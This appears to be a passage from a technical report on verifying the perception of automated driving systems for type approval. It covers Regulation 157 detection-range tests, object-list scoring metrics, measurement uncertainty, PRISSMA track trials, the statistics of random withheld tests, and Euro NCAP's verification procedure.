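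The regulation defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal, allowing for the ageing of its sensors. If a car's sensors will lose 5% of their range over its life, it therefore has to detect the motorcycle at 158 metres when new to still detect it at 150 metres at the end. The definition gives no percentage for "reliably", so it is unclear whether nine detections out of ten are enough.

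A car that changes lanes also needs enough detection range behind it. If it detects nobody in the next lane, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from the limit of its rearward range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. That vehicle must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 80 km/h behind a lorry, on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, needs a rearward range of about 113 metres to overtake: 9 for a delay of 0.4 seconds, 82 while the other vehicle slows down, and 22 for the one-second gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) records that the UN forum has since limited ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

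### The field-of-view test

Under Regulation 157, the technical service must verify that the car detects a road user at the declared range or farther. In the field-of-view test, the car approaches a motorcycle target and a stationary pedestrian target. Testers place each target in the car's own lane and at the outer edge of each neighbouring lane. The motorcycle target includes a rider, so it is larger than a motorcycle whose rider has walked to the crash barrier.

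In the lane-edge runs, the assessor needs a signal from inside the system to tell whether the car detected the motorcycle. Nothing blocks the car's lane, so a car that detects the motorcycle at 150 metres may drive past in the same way as one that never detects it.

On a straight road, a vehicle in the next lane does little to test the width of the field of view at long range. With lanes 3.75 metres wide, the outer edge of the next lane is 5.6 metres from the middle of the car's own lane, which at 150 metres is about 2 degrees from straight ahead. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a motorcycle in the car's own lane at that distance is about 11 metres to one side of straight ahead. An assessor who wants to test the width of the field of view at long range should therefore use a bend.

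A motorcycle target approaches in each neighbouring lane to test detection at the sides. For systems that change lanes, further runs put a motorcycle 9 metres to the side of the car, ahead of it and coming from behind.

Some systems also recognise other vehicles' indicators. The manufacturer declares the area in which its system can do this, and testers switch on the indicator of a vehicle placed at random within that area, so that the manufacturer can't prepare for one spot. They must use different types of vehicle, including a car and a motorcycle. A manufacturer can avoid the test by declaring no such area, but its system must then follow stricter rules when other vehicles are close to the lane it is about to enter.

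The regulation also requires the system to keep checking its detection range after approval. One example it gives is checking that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started. This check has no ground truth, so a system that overestimates distances could pass it wrongly.

### Avoidable, difficult and unavoidable collisions

A collision counts against the car only if the car could have avoided it. The difficult range described earlier begins where the car has to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and guidance in Regulation 157 ends it at 7.6. At 130 km/h, leaving out reaction time, the classes correspond to these distances:

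| Class | Braking needed | Distance to the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Less than 5 m/s² | More than 130 m |
| Difficult | 5 to 7.6 m/s² | 86 to 130 m |
| Unavoidable | More than 7.6 m/s² | Less than 86 m |

The upper limit of 7.6 m/s² is lower than good tyres allow on a dry road. It comes from a model of a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. With these delays, this driver needs about 138 metres to stop from 130 km/h. If the assessor includes the delays, a motorcycle revealed at 110 metres moves from the difficult class to the unavoidable one.

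The assessor should choose the method before the run, because the class determines what counts as a pass. The car must avoid the collision in the first two classes, but it may hit the target in the unavoidable class, because that test checks only its control strategy. Under the regulation, automated systems should avoid some collisions that the model driver could not, so the human limit is lenient for a system that reacts in half a second.

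The guidance includes a second model with four classes: easy, medium, difficult and unavoidable. An authority may use either model or its own method, so two authorities could class the same cut-in differently. The first model's charts show no difficult or unavoidable cases when a vehicle ahead only brakes. To test the difficult range under that model, an assessor needs vehicles that cut in or obstacles that appear suddenly.

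### Braking for harmless objects

Like the EU regulation, Regulation 157 includes a run over a harmless object, such as a manhole lid, to catch cars that brake hard unnecessarily. The system fails if it starts an emergency manoeuvre with a braking demand above 5 metres per second squared. Testers repeat the run behind a car and behind a motorcycle, so that the object appears late from under the vehicle in front.

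The limit is generous, since a car can brake at 4.9 metres per second squared for two seconds, lose 35 km/h and still pass, though a lorry close behind might hit it. Checking the object list would be more informative. If the list contains a solid obstacle where the lid is, the system has made a perception error even if the planner brakes gently.

### Scoring an object list

Scoring a list starts with matching its entries to the true objects. A common method is to choose the pairs that minimize the total distance between entries and their matched objects, rejecting any pair that is too far apart. Unmatched true objects are misses, and unmatched entries are false detections.

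Suppose the list updates ten times a second and the car approaches the motorcycle at 130 km/h, or 3.6 metres per update. The testers accept a pair only if the positions are within 2 metres of each other:

| True distance | Listed distance | Listed speed | Listed type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170.0 m | No entry | | | Miss |
| 166.4 m | 169.5 m | 14 km/h | Car | Miss and false detection |
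| 162.8 m | No entry | | | Miss |
| 159.2 m | 160.4 m | 6 km/h | Car | Match, wrong type |
| 155.6 m | 156.1 m | 2 km/h | Motorcycle | Match |
| 151.9 m | 152.2 m | 0 km/h | Motorcycle | Match |

The system found the motorcycle in three of six updates, so its recall is 50%. Three of its four entries were matches, so its precision is 75%. The matched entries are off by an average of 0.7 metres in distance and 2.7 km/h in speed. These averages leave out the worst entry, because it was too far off to match. A stricter matching limit therefore makes a system look more accurate but also adds misses and false detections.

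The distance of first detection also depends on the rule. It is 166 metres if any entry near the motorcycle counts, 159 if the entry has to match and stay on the list, and 156 if the type must also be right. All three exceed 150 metres, but if the distances were closer to that threshold, the choice of rule could decide whether the system passes. The middle rule makes the most sense for stopping in time, because a planner should not brake hard for an entry that vanishes a tenth of a second later, but it should stop for a stationary vehicle in the lane whether the entry is labelled a car or a motorcycle.

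*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 2-metre limit. It points out that an object listed 2.1 metres from its true position counts as a miss, even though a real planner could cope with the error. On a motorway, the direction of the error also matters. At 150 metres, an error of 2 metres along the road hardly affects braking, but the same error across the road can put the motorcycle in the next lane.

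Other rules compare outlines instead of centres. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures the distance between listed and true corners, because planning depends on how much clearance the vehicle has. If a 16-metre lorry parked on the hard shoulder is listed with the right centre but a heading wrong by 5 degrees, the centre error is zero, but the rear corner is off by 0.7 metres. The lorry may then stick out into the lane even though the list shows it clear of the lane.

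### Weighting errors by their effect on safety

Recall and precision count a missed motorcycle in the car's lane and a missed car parked behind a fence as equal errors. Several research groups have proposed scores that weight errors by their possible consequences. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) scores objects and lane markings together. A system can locate the motorcycle correctly and still assign it to the next lane if it misplaces the lane marking.

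The direction of a position error also matters, but an ordinary position score ignores it. Suppose the planner aims to stop 5 metres behind a motorcycle. If the perception system consistently places the motorcycle 10 metres too near, the car stops 15 metres away, but if it places the motorcycle 10 metres too far away, the car hits it.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalises detections that place an object too far away or do not cover the whole side facing the car. The study measured how closely scores for perception software correlated with the collision rate of simulated cars using that software, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Average precision, the standard measure, reached 0.70, and a broader standard score that includes position and speed errors reached 0.81. The safety score alone also reached 0.81, but its average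 with the broader score reached 0.93. This supports adding safety weights to the usual measures rather than replacing them. Because the comparison was done in simulation, it provides little evidence about sensor faults that a simulator does not reproduce.

Kaul and colleagues convert errors into physical quantities. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. If the object is stationary, their formula is the detection-range formula rearranged:

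a = v² ÷ 2(d − vt)

The researchers assume a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the system doesn't detect a motorcycle until it is 160 metres away, a car travelling at 130 km/h must brake at 4.4 metres per second squared. If detection comes at 100 metres, the car must brake at 7.3 metres per second squared, which the researchers class as an emergency. For a false detection, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by responding to it. In one recording, a ghost object stayed on the system's list of detected objects for 19 seconds. Responding to it would never have required braking above 1.6 metres per second squared, but the estimated total speed loss was 26 km/h.

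Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for concern. Their method raises many false alarms because it checks whether two vehicles could collide without using lane information. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that the method rated critical were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find cases to examine more closely, not for safety certification.

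For approval, a few separate limits are easier to defend than a single weighted score, which could let excellent results for cars make up for a missed motorcycle. For a motorcycle, an assessor might require first detection at 150 metres, no long gap in the object list afterwards, and a sideways error too small to put the motorcycle in another lane. A brief gap need not be a failure, since the rule in Regulation 157 is only that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event. The manufacturer has to explain in the audit how its design ensures this.

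### Pass limits under measurement uncertainty

Suppose the limit is 150 metres and the reference system puts the first detection at 150.8 metres. Whether the car has passed depends on how accurate that figure is. If the clocks typically disagree by 20 milliseconds, as assumed earlier, the typical error at 130 km/h is 0.72 metres. Testers commonly double the typical error to get a range that contains the true value about 95% of the time, here 1.4 metres either way. The true distance could therefore be anywhere from 149.4 to 152.2 metres.

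To be confident of a pass, the assessor has to add the uncertainty to the limit:

| Typical clock error | Uncertainty | Clear pass | Clear fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1.4 m | 151.4 m or more | 148.6 m or less |
| 5 ms | 0.4 m | 150.4 m or more | 149.6 m or less |
| 1 ms | 0.1 m | 150.1 m or more | 149.9 m or less |

A result between the two limits is undecided. Better clocks would prevent most disputes over such results. Treating one as a fail penalizes the manufacturer for poor instruments, while treating it as a pass puts the risk on other road users. The paragraph of Regulation 157 that requires the check makes no allowance for measurement error, so the assessor should agree with the manufacturer beforehand on how to treat these results.

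For a maximum, the assessor instead subtracts the uncertainty from the limit. If testers can measure braking only to within 0.1 metres per second squared, they can confirm that a car stayed within a limit of 5 only if they measure 4.9 or less.

Sometimes the uncertainty is larger than the tolerance. Suppose the assessor allows a sideways error of 0.5 metres at a distance of 150 metres. A typical heading error of 0.1 degrees in the reference system shifts the target by 0.26 metres, or 0.52 metres when doubled. No result can then be a clear pass, even if the object list matches the reference perfectly. With a heading error of 0.01 degrees, the car passes if its measured error is 0.45 metres or less.

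The software's processing delay can also determine the result. If the sensors record the motorcycle at 152 metres and the delay is again 100 milliseconds, the car is 148.4 metres from it when the entry reaches the planner. The regulation's definition of detection range includes generating a control signal, so the range is measured at the later moment and the car fails.

### Track tests in the PRISSMA project

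The French research project PRISSMA, which ran from 2021 to 2024, tried out approval tests for vehicles that use artificial intelligence. Marliere, Habib and colleagues describe the project's track tests at Montlhéry, near Paris, in *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process*. The team used a Volkswagen Golf with a driver-assistance system, a Renault Zoe equipped by the company Nexyad, and a prototype robotaxi from the supplier Valeo. It classed only the robotaxi as highly automated.

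The tests fell into four categories. Repeatability tests ran the same scenario many times, and robustness tests changed details such as speed, angle and overlap. "Pre-critical" tests checked whether the car anticipated trouble, for example near a badly parked vehicle. "Random" tests used scenarios that were new to the system. A car passed if it reacted and avoided a collision, and failed if it did not react or reacted too late.

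Marliere and colleagues deliberately print only extracts of the results, apparently mostly for the Golf:

| Category | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Cyclist ahead, travelling the same way | 10 of 10 passed |
| Robustness | Same, with varied details | 9 of 10 passed |
| Robustness | Stationary car on the emergency lane | 8 of 10 passed |
| Random | Car ahead pulls aside and reveals a cyclist | Good reaction |

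In the three failed robustness runs, the car hit the target or the test driver had to intervene. The summary tables still list all the robustness tests as successful, which shows why a pass criterion has to cover the whole series as well as each run. If the car must avoid every collision, a series with 8 successful runs out of 10 is a fail.

The selection of scenarios also biases the results in the car's favour. The team first tried each scenario informally, without measuring equipment, and kept only those the car could handle. After two or three failed attempts at each, it dropped two scenarios with crossing pedestrians and one with a stationary object on the motorway as not relevant for this car. That is reasonable for a driver-assistance system that is not claimed to handle them, but for an ADS with motorways in its ODD, the failure with the stationary object would have been the most important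 result.

These tests can't show whether perception was at fault, because the criterion covers only the vehicle's behaviour. In the dropped motorway scenario, the Golf may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object and ignored it by design.

The random category was closest to an unannounced test, although the team invented the scenario instead of drawing it at random. The Golf kept a safe distance from the car ahead, then slowed down behind the cyclist after that car pulled aside. Marliere and colleagues concluded that such tests are feasible and recommended new ones for approval, to avoid "type approval overfitting". They also found that none of the three vehicles was perfectly repeatable, so the 10 out of 10 is not typical of the whole campaign.

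### Access to the object list

Manufacturers may be reluctant to supply object lists, which are proprietary, because a competitor could use a detailed log to work out how a system performs and where it is weak. The format of the lists also differs between manufacturers, so an assessor may need help to read them.

Open software makes perception much easier to check. In another part of PRISSMA, the team ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator. Openpilot's internal messages include the distance it perceives to the vehicle ahead, which the team could compare directly with the true distance. The accuracy varied between clear weather, fog and snow. Openpilot also behaved slightly differently when the team replayed an identical scenario. The team still had no threshold for deciding which differences were acceptable. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues had also found no common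 method for real-world perception tests and no settled answer to when a system perceives its surroundings "well enough".

With a closed system, the assessor can ask for less than the full list. The detection-range test requires only the entries near the target, each with a type, position, speed and time. The car could write these to the assessor's own recorder during the run, which would prevent later editing but would not prove that the planner used the same data. The assessor can still check for contradictions, such as the car starting to brake before the motorcycle appears in the log.

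An assessor without internal data can still draw some conclusions from when the car starts braking. If it begins to slow for the motorcycle at 155 metres, it must have detected the motorcycle by then, which can confirm that its detection range is sufficient. If it begins at 120 metres, it may have detected the motorcycle late, or detected it early and waited to brake, so the later braking doesn't prove that the range is insufficient.

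### Driving systems that produce no object list

Some recent systems have no separate perception stage. Instead, a single learned system, called an end-to-end model, turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. Liao and colleagues explain that early end-to-end models often produced only a path, whereas many recent ones also produce detected objects and a map as intermediate outputs. Newer vision-language-action models add language understanding and can explain their actions in words. Such an explanation may mention a motorcycle without giving its position or speed, so it doesn't count as an object list.

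When an end-to-end model does produce a list, the list is still informative. Liao and colleagues retrained one such model, SparseDrive, with extra weight on whichever side of each object was nearest the car. On recorded drives, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%. Better detection of the parts that matter for safety evidently improved the planning. An assessor using only the standard score would have preferred the original model, despite its higher collision rate.

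However, the planning part of such a model may also use information that is not in the list. It could avoid a motorcycle that is missing from the list, or ignore one that is on it. A correct list is therefore weaker evidence of what the car will do next than it would be if the planner used only the list.

If the model produces no list of detected road users, the assessor can compare two otherwise identical approaches, one with the motorcycle in the lane and one without. The system first responded to the motorcycle at the distance where the planned path or braking command begins to differ between the two. This fits Regulation 157's definition, which requires a control signal and does not mention a list. The comparison does not work for targets at the edge of a neighbouring lane, because a good system may have no reason to respond to them. For those runs, the assessor could move the target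 into the car's lane or require the manufacturer to add an output that reports detected road users. If the manufacturer adds an output, the assessor would have to check that it reflects what the model uses.

Regulators may also move away from testing learned software directly. GlobalAutoRegs describes a Dutch proposal of October 2026 to regulate artificial intelligence in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, development, testing and monitoring. It is meant to avoid separate test procedures for each AI product and a new approval after each model update. That would suit systems with no object list, but an audit of processes cannot show how far from a motorcycle a particular car responds.

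## How much a limited number of withheld tests can show

A car that fails in a small share of scenarios can still pass every test an assessor has time to run. The risk of this depends on the size of that share, the number of tests, and how the assessor chose them.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose the motorway system never detects a motorcycle in time at 130 km/h but copes with everything else. In the earlier list of 540 combinations, 27 have a motorcycle at that speed, so the system fails in 5% of them. One random test has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and two independent tests both miss it with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95. If a system fails in a share p of its scenarios, the chance that n random tests expose it is therefore:

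1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 20, the chance is 64%, so more than a third of such systems would pass all 20 tests. Other values give:

| Share of scenarios failed | 5 tests | 20 tests | 59 tests | 299 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

A pairwise plan would be certain to find this fault, because it depends on only two conditions.

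Suppose the authority had published its 20 tests in advance, and one of them has a motorcycle at 130 km/h, at dusk, in rain, on the left of the lane. The developer trains the software until the car passes that test, but the car still fails in 26 other combinations. It will pass the published tests however often the assessor repeats them, whereas 20 random tests would still have a 63% chance of exposing the fault. This comparison assumes that the developer fixes only the published case. A developer that improved its detection of motorcycles in general would have removed the fault.

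Intermittent faults are harder to find. If the car misses the motorcycle in one run out of five, the chance that a random run fails drops from 5% to 1%, and 20 tests find the fault only 18% of the time. An assessor with time for 60 runs should use 60 different scenarios instead of running 20 scenarios three times each. Using 60 scenarios raises the chance of finding the constant fault from 64% to 95%, and the intermittent one from 39% to 45%. Repeats are more useful after a failure, when the assessor has to show that it was not a fluke.

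### What a clean record supports

The same formula gives the number of passes an assessor needs. To rule out a failure share of p with 95% confidence, the chance that such a system passes all n tests must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p)

For p = 5% the result is 58.4, so the assessor needs 59 passes without a failure. Engineers call this 95% reliability at 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 passes. The number of passes needed is roughly three divided by p. At 15 minutes a test, the two programmes would take about 15 and 75 hours of track time. Twenty passes without a failure support a reliability of only 86% at the same confidence.

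The 95% confidence means that a car that fails in 5% or more of scenarios would pass all 59 tests less than one time in 20, not that a car that passes them all has a 95% chance of being reliable.

A single failure does not necessarily rule out approval, but it increases the number of tests needed to 93 to support 95% reliability and 473 to support 99%. The assessor has to set the number of tests and permitted failures beforehand, because continuing to test until the results look good reduces confidence in them below 95%.

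Repeated applications cause a similar problem. A system that fails in 5% of scenarios has about a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests in a random set. If the manufacturer can apply ten times, with a new random set each time, the system has a 39% chance of passing at least once, even if nobody improves it. An authority should therefore ask about earlier attempts, including those made with other authorities.

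The zero-failure rule can also reject good systems. A system that fails in only 1% of scenarios has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 tests. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must fail in no more than about one scenario in 1,150. Manufacturers are therefore likely to press for fewer tests or to be allowed some failures.

### Conditions behind the figures

These calculations hold only if the tests are drawn at random from all the conditions the claim covers. Euro NCAP runs its frontal-collision tests on a dry track, with visibility of more than a kilometre and no bridges or gantries over the test area. Testers may not drive towards the sun in direct sunlight. Random tests under those rules, however many an assessor ran, would provide no evidence about whether a system can detect motorcycles in mist or against a low sun.

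The runs must also be independent. Sixty runs on one afternoon share a car, a sensor calibration and similar light. If they fall into 12 groups of five, and the runs in each group always pass or fail together, the 60 runs provide only as much evidence as 12 independent tests. Passing all 60 would then support 78% reliability instead of 95%.

The most awkward condition is that the assessor has to draw each combination about as often as it occurs on the road. The list of 540 combinations gives a loose tyre the same weight as a stationary car, although drivers probably do not meet them equally often. Fifty-nine clean tests from that list therefore support a claim about 95% of the list, but not about 95% of what the car will encounter.

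Those frequencies depend heavily on place. Peng cites a General Motors report in which the number of situations per mile, such as left turns and lanes blocked by construction, could differ by a factor of 40 between San Francisco and Phoenix. An assessor who took the weights from one city could badly misjudge how a car would perform in the other.

### Hard tests and weighted samples

Drawing scenarios at random to match real driving wastes most of the track time on easy cases. An assessor who wants to find faults should choose hard ones, such as a dark motorcycle half hidden by a lorry. If the car fails in 10% of hard cases, 20 such tests have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure. The 10% rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving, which contains far fewer hard cases.

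An assessor can estimate a rate by testing hard cases more often than they occur and then giving each of those results less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Peng proposed it for the accelerated part of the Mcity test and notes that it is already used to stress-test financial institutions and to study failures in communication systems, where the events of interest are also rare.

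Suppose 1% of a car's encounters with stationary vehicles are hard and 99% are easy. The assessor runs 50 tests of each kind, and the car fails five of the hard ones. The weight of each test is the share of its kind in real driving divided by its share in the sample:

| Kind of encounter | Share in real driving | Share in sample | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 5 of 50 |
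| Easy | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 of 50 |

estimated failure rate = (5 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 100 = 0.1%

Without weights, the failure rate estimated from the 100 tests would be 5%, which is 50 times too high. If the assessor had drawn scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in real driving, it would have taken about 5,000 tests to see five failures of this kind.

The estimate of 0.1% is fragile, however. A single failure among the easy tests would have raised it to 2.1%. Fifty easy tests without a failure can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 6% in easy cases. The low estimate therefore depends on the assessor having sorted encounters correctly into easy and hard. This is feasible for distances and speeds, but the IIHS pedestrian trials showed that it is not feasible for appearance. The estimate also depends on the assumed share of hard encounters, and would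 triple if that share were 3% instead of 1%.

### Track tests and crash rates

Even a failure rate of 0.1% per encounter is hard to compare with human drivers' safety, because their serious crashes are rare. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts American road deaths in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 146 million kilometres.

The clean-record formula also works for distance. A fleet would have to drive 272 million miles (438 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.10 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 100 km/h day and night would need five years. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. The required distance grows as human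 driving becomes safer. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths, it would have been 252 million miles.

Other estimates reach billions of miles because they are for claims that are harder to prove, such as an improvement over human drivers. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, and Volvo gave the same distance for a 50% improvement. The paper argues that the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution used in these models is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and it proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. A better distribution changes the required distance, but fatal crashes would still be too rare to measure on a track.

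A track programme stages dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a car on the motorway finds a stationary vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 km. If 299 clean tests, meaning tests without a failure, have limited the failure rate to 1%, the car could still hit such a vehicle once every 10 million km. Not every collision kills, but this limit is about 15 times the death rate from all crashes with human drivers, which is one per 146 million km. To lower the limit to that rate, the assessor would need almost 4,400 clean tests, or about 1,100 hours on the track, for this one kind of event.

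More track time would not solve the remaining problems. The figure of 100,000 km is an assumption that only data from real roads can replace. Track tests also cannot measure crashes in scenarios that nobody thought to stage. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore propose combining approval with monitored deployment, in which the applicant uploads detailed driving data from the road. The data would show unsafe behaviour and scenarios missing from the original tests.

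The long distances also depend on the assumption that nobody knows anything about the car beyond its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list on system safety, considers this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. It recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence people could justify beforehand.

The same reasoning shows what a few withheld tests are worth. Suppose that, after reading the safety case, an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the car has a fault affecting 5% of scenarios, and a 90% chance that it has no significant fault. After 20 clean random tests, the chance of the fault falls to:

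0.1 × 0.36 ÷ (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9) = 4%

After the car passes 59 withheld tests, the chance that it is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If the developer could tune the car to all the tests, the chance would stay at 10%, because a faulty car would pass too. The result depends on the initial estimate of 10%, so an assessor who trusts the safety case too much will still be too confident after the tests.

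### Checking the manufacturer's predictions

A small sample can achieve more as a check on a large body of existing results. Suppose the manufacturer of the motorway system has simulated all 540 combinations and predicts the distance at which the car will detect the object in each. After receiving the predictions, the assessor draws five motorcycle tests at random and measures the distances on the track:

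| Conditions | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 190 m | 183 m | −7 m |
| Day, rain | 172 m | 165 m | −7 m |
| Dusk, dry | 180 m | 171 m | −9 m |
| Dusk, rain | 165 m | 155 m | −10 m |
| Night, dry | 161 m | 151 m | −10 m |

The car meets the 150-metre requirement in all five tests, which alone would show very little. But the simulator overestimates the distance by an average of 8.6 metres, and the errors vary little, so the true average error is probably between 6.7 and 10.5 metres. If the manufacturer predicted 155 metres for a scenario that the assessor did not test, such as a motorcycle at night in rain, subtracting the average error would give about 146 metres, which casts doubt on whether the car would meet the requirement.

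This works only if the simulator makes similar errors elsewhere. In the example, the error grows as the light fades, so the distance at night in rain may be even shorter than 146 metres. The predictions must also come before the draw, or the manufacturer could adjust the simulator to fit those few points.

In de Gelder and Op den Camp's scheme, a worse result than the applicant reported counts as a non-conformity, even if the car passes the test. The car might start with 100 points and lose between one and three for each non-conformity. It fails the assessment if it reaches zero. The scheme does not penalise a better result than reported, because the applicant may have reported its worst case.

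### Euro NCAP's verification tests

Euro NCAP has applied this method to driver assistance on a large scale since January 2026. It publishes a grid of test conditions for each frontal-collision scenario. The grid for a stationary motorcycle has 40 cells, one for each combination of eight speeds from 10 to 80 km/h and five points of impact across the front of the car. The manufacturer predicts the result in every cell as a colour. At a test speed of 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow means an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20 km/h, brown up to 30 km/h, and red above 30 km/h.

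Euro NCAP then draws cells at random, leaving out those the manufacturer predicted would be red. For the stationary motorcycle scenario, it draws three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range, where the tests include minor complications. Some crossing scenarios have five standard tests instead of three. A car whose manufacturer claims some performance in every cell faces 129 of these verification tests, not counting the head-on scenarios, which the laboratories normally do not run.

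Euro NCAP accepts an impact speed up to 2 km/h outside the predicted band to allow for differences between laboratories. If the car still does worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes that cell if both succeed. This retest rule is lenient towards intermittent faults. A car that fails to detect the motorcycle in one run out of five would pass the check 93% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8).

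The manufacturer may support its predictions with simulations or simply state them, which Euro NCAP calls self-claim. The form of support affects how much of the predicted score the car keeps in the standard range:

| Verification tests passed | Prediction from simulation | Self-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

Five tests in a grid of 40 cells are enough to discourage widespread exaggeration. If the manufacturer had overstated ten cells, five random draws would include at least one of them 78% of the time. With only two overstated cells, the chance falls to 24%. Across all 129 tests, a manufacturer that overstated 5% of its cells would almost certainly lose points somewhere, but most of the overstated cells would probably go undetected.

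Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) requires simulations to pass a further check. The laboratory runs the selected cells on the track, and software compares the results with the manufacturer's simulations of them. For scenarios such as the stationary motorcycle, the provisional limits on the difference are 0.2 seconds for the start of braking, 1 metre for the remaining distance and 1 metre per second for the impact speed. The car's deceleration curves must also match well enough to score at least 0.5 on a standard scale. If fewer than 75% of the tests in a group of scenarios meet these criteria, Euro NCAP treats the predictions for that group as self-claims.

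The simulations may assume "perfect perception", in which the model registers every object within the sensors' idealised field of view. They therefore predict how the car will behave if its perception works. If the real car detects an object late on the track, it should brake later than the simulated one. In the extended range, Euro NCAP compares only the deceleration curves, and it first shifts them so that braking starts at the same moment. This removes the delay from the comparison, so a late detection would not count against the simulation, although it could still make the car miss its predicted result.

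Euro NCAP also awards points for coping with changes to the basic scenario, which it calls robustness layers. For some, such as turning the stationary motorcycle by 10 or 20 degrees, it picks one at random and includes it in the verification tests. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the test without the change, and the car loses the points for that layer in the scenario.

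Most of the layers that matter for perception get much less scrutiny. The manufacturer supplies data from real driving for targets with a different colour or shape, bad weather and sun glare, and the protocol includes no verification test for these. Euro NCAP may request one for darkness and clutter around a motorcycle. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) details the set-ups for pedestrian and cyclist tests. It lists nine kinds of clutter for a pedestrian crossing from the near side, including a dark parked SUV, a litter bin and a row of bollards. Although a laboratory picks one at random, a developer could rehearse all nine beforehand.

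An approval authority could use Euro NCAP's procedure but would need to change the sample and the consequences of a wrong prediction. Euro NCAP can deduct points, whereas an authority has to decide whether a missed motorcycle is acceptable at all. The stationary-motorcycle grid also stops at 80 km/h. The grid for a motorcycle that brakes ahead of the car goes up to 130 km/h, but above 80 km/h the laboratories normally rely on evidence from the manufacturer because of the limits of the dummy's platform and the risk of damage. Euro NCAP randomly chooses which of these higher-speed results the manufacturer must document, and it reserves the right to test any of them itself.

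### Retesting after a software update

An update can fix one fault and introduce another, so a clean record applies in full only to the software version that produced it. If a manufacturer changed its perception software every month and the authority ran a full sample of 59 tests each time, it would need 708 tests a year, or about 177 hours on the track. The distance calculations have the same problem, because 272 million miles count as one record only if nothing relevant about the cars changes over that distance.

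How much earlier evidence remains valid after a software update depends on what changed. If only the planner changed, the assessor can run the new software on sensor recordings from the earlier tests and check that it produces identical object lists. If it does, the earlier detection distances still hold, and the assessor needs new track tests only for how the car responds. If the perception software changed, identical lists are weaker evidence, because the developer may have used those recordings to check its own work. The update could still have made the car perform worse in scenarios the recordings don't cover.

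Repeating the old tests on the track has the same weakness, because the developer now knows those scenarios. The repeated tests can show that the car has lost an ability, but the assessor should also draw new ones. Twenty new tests after each update would have a 64% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of scenarios. If the fault remained through three updates, the 60 tests would have a 95% chance of finding it. Customers would be driving with the fault in the meantime, so this gradual approach suits small changes better than a new camera or a retrained perception model.

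The manufacturer's simulations can help the assessor choose which combinations to test. Suppose the manufacturer simulates the old and new versions in all 540 combinations, and the results differ noticeably in 30. The assessor could test ten of those 30 on the track, along with another ten drawn at random from the 510 that appear unchanged. The first ten are more likely to reveal a problem that the manufacturer already suspects. The other ten check for changes the simulator missed, which is a serious possibility if it assumes perfect perception.
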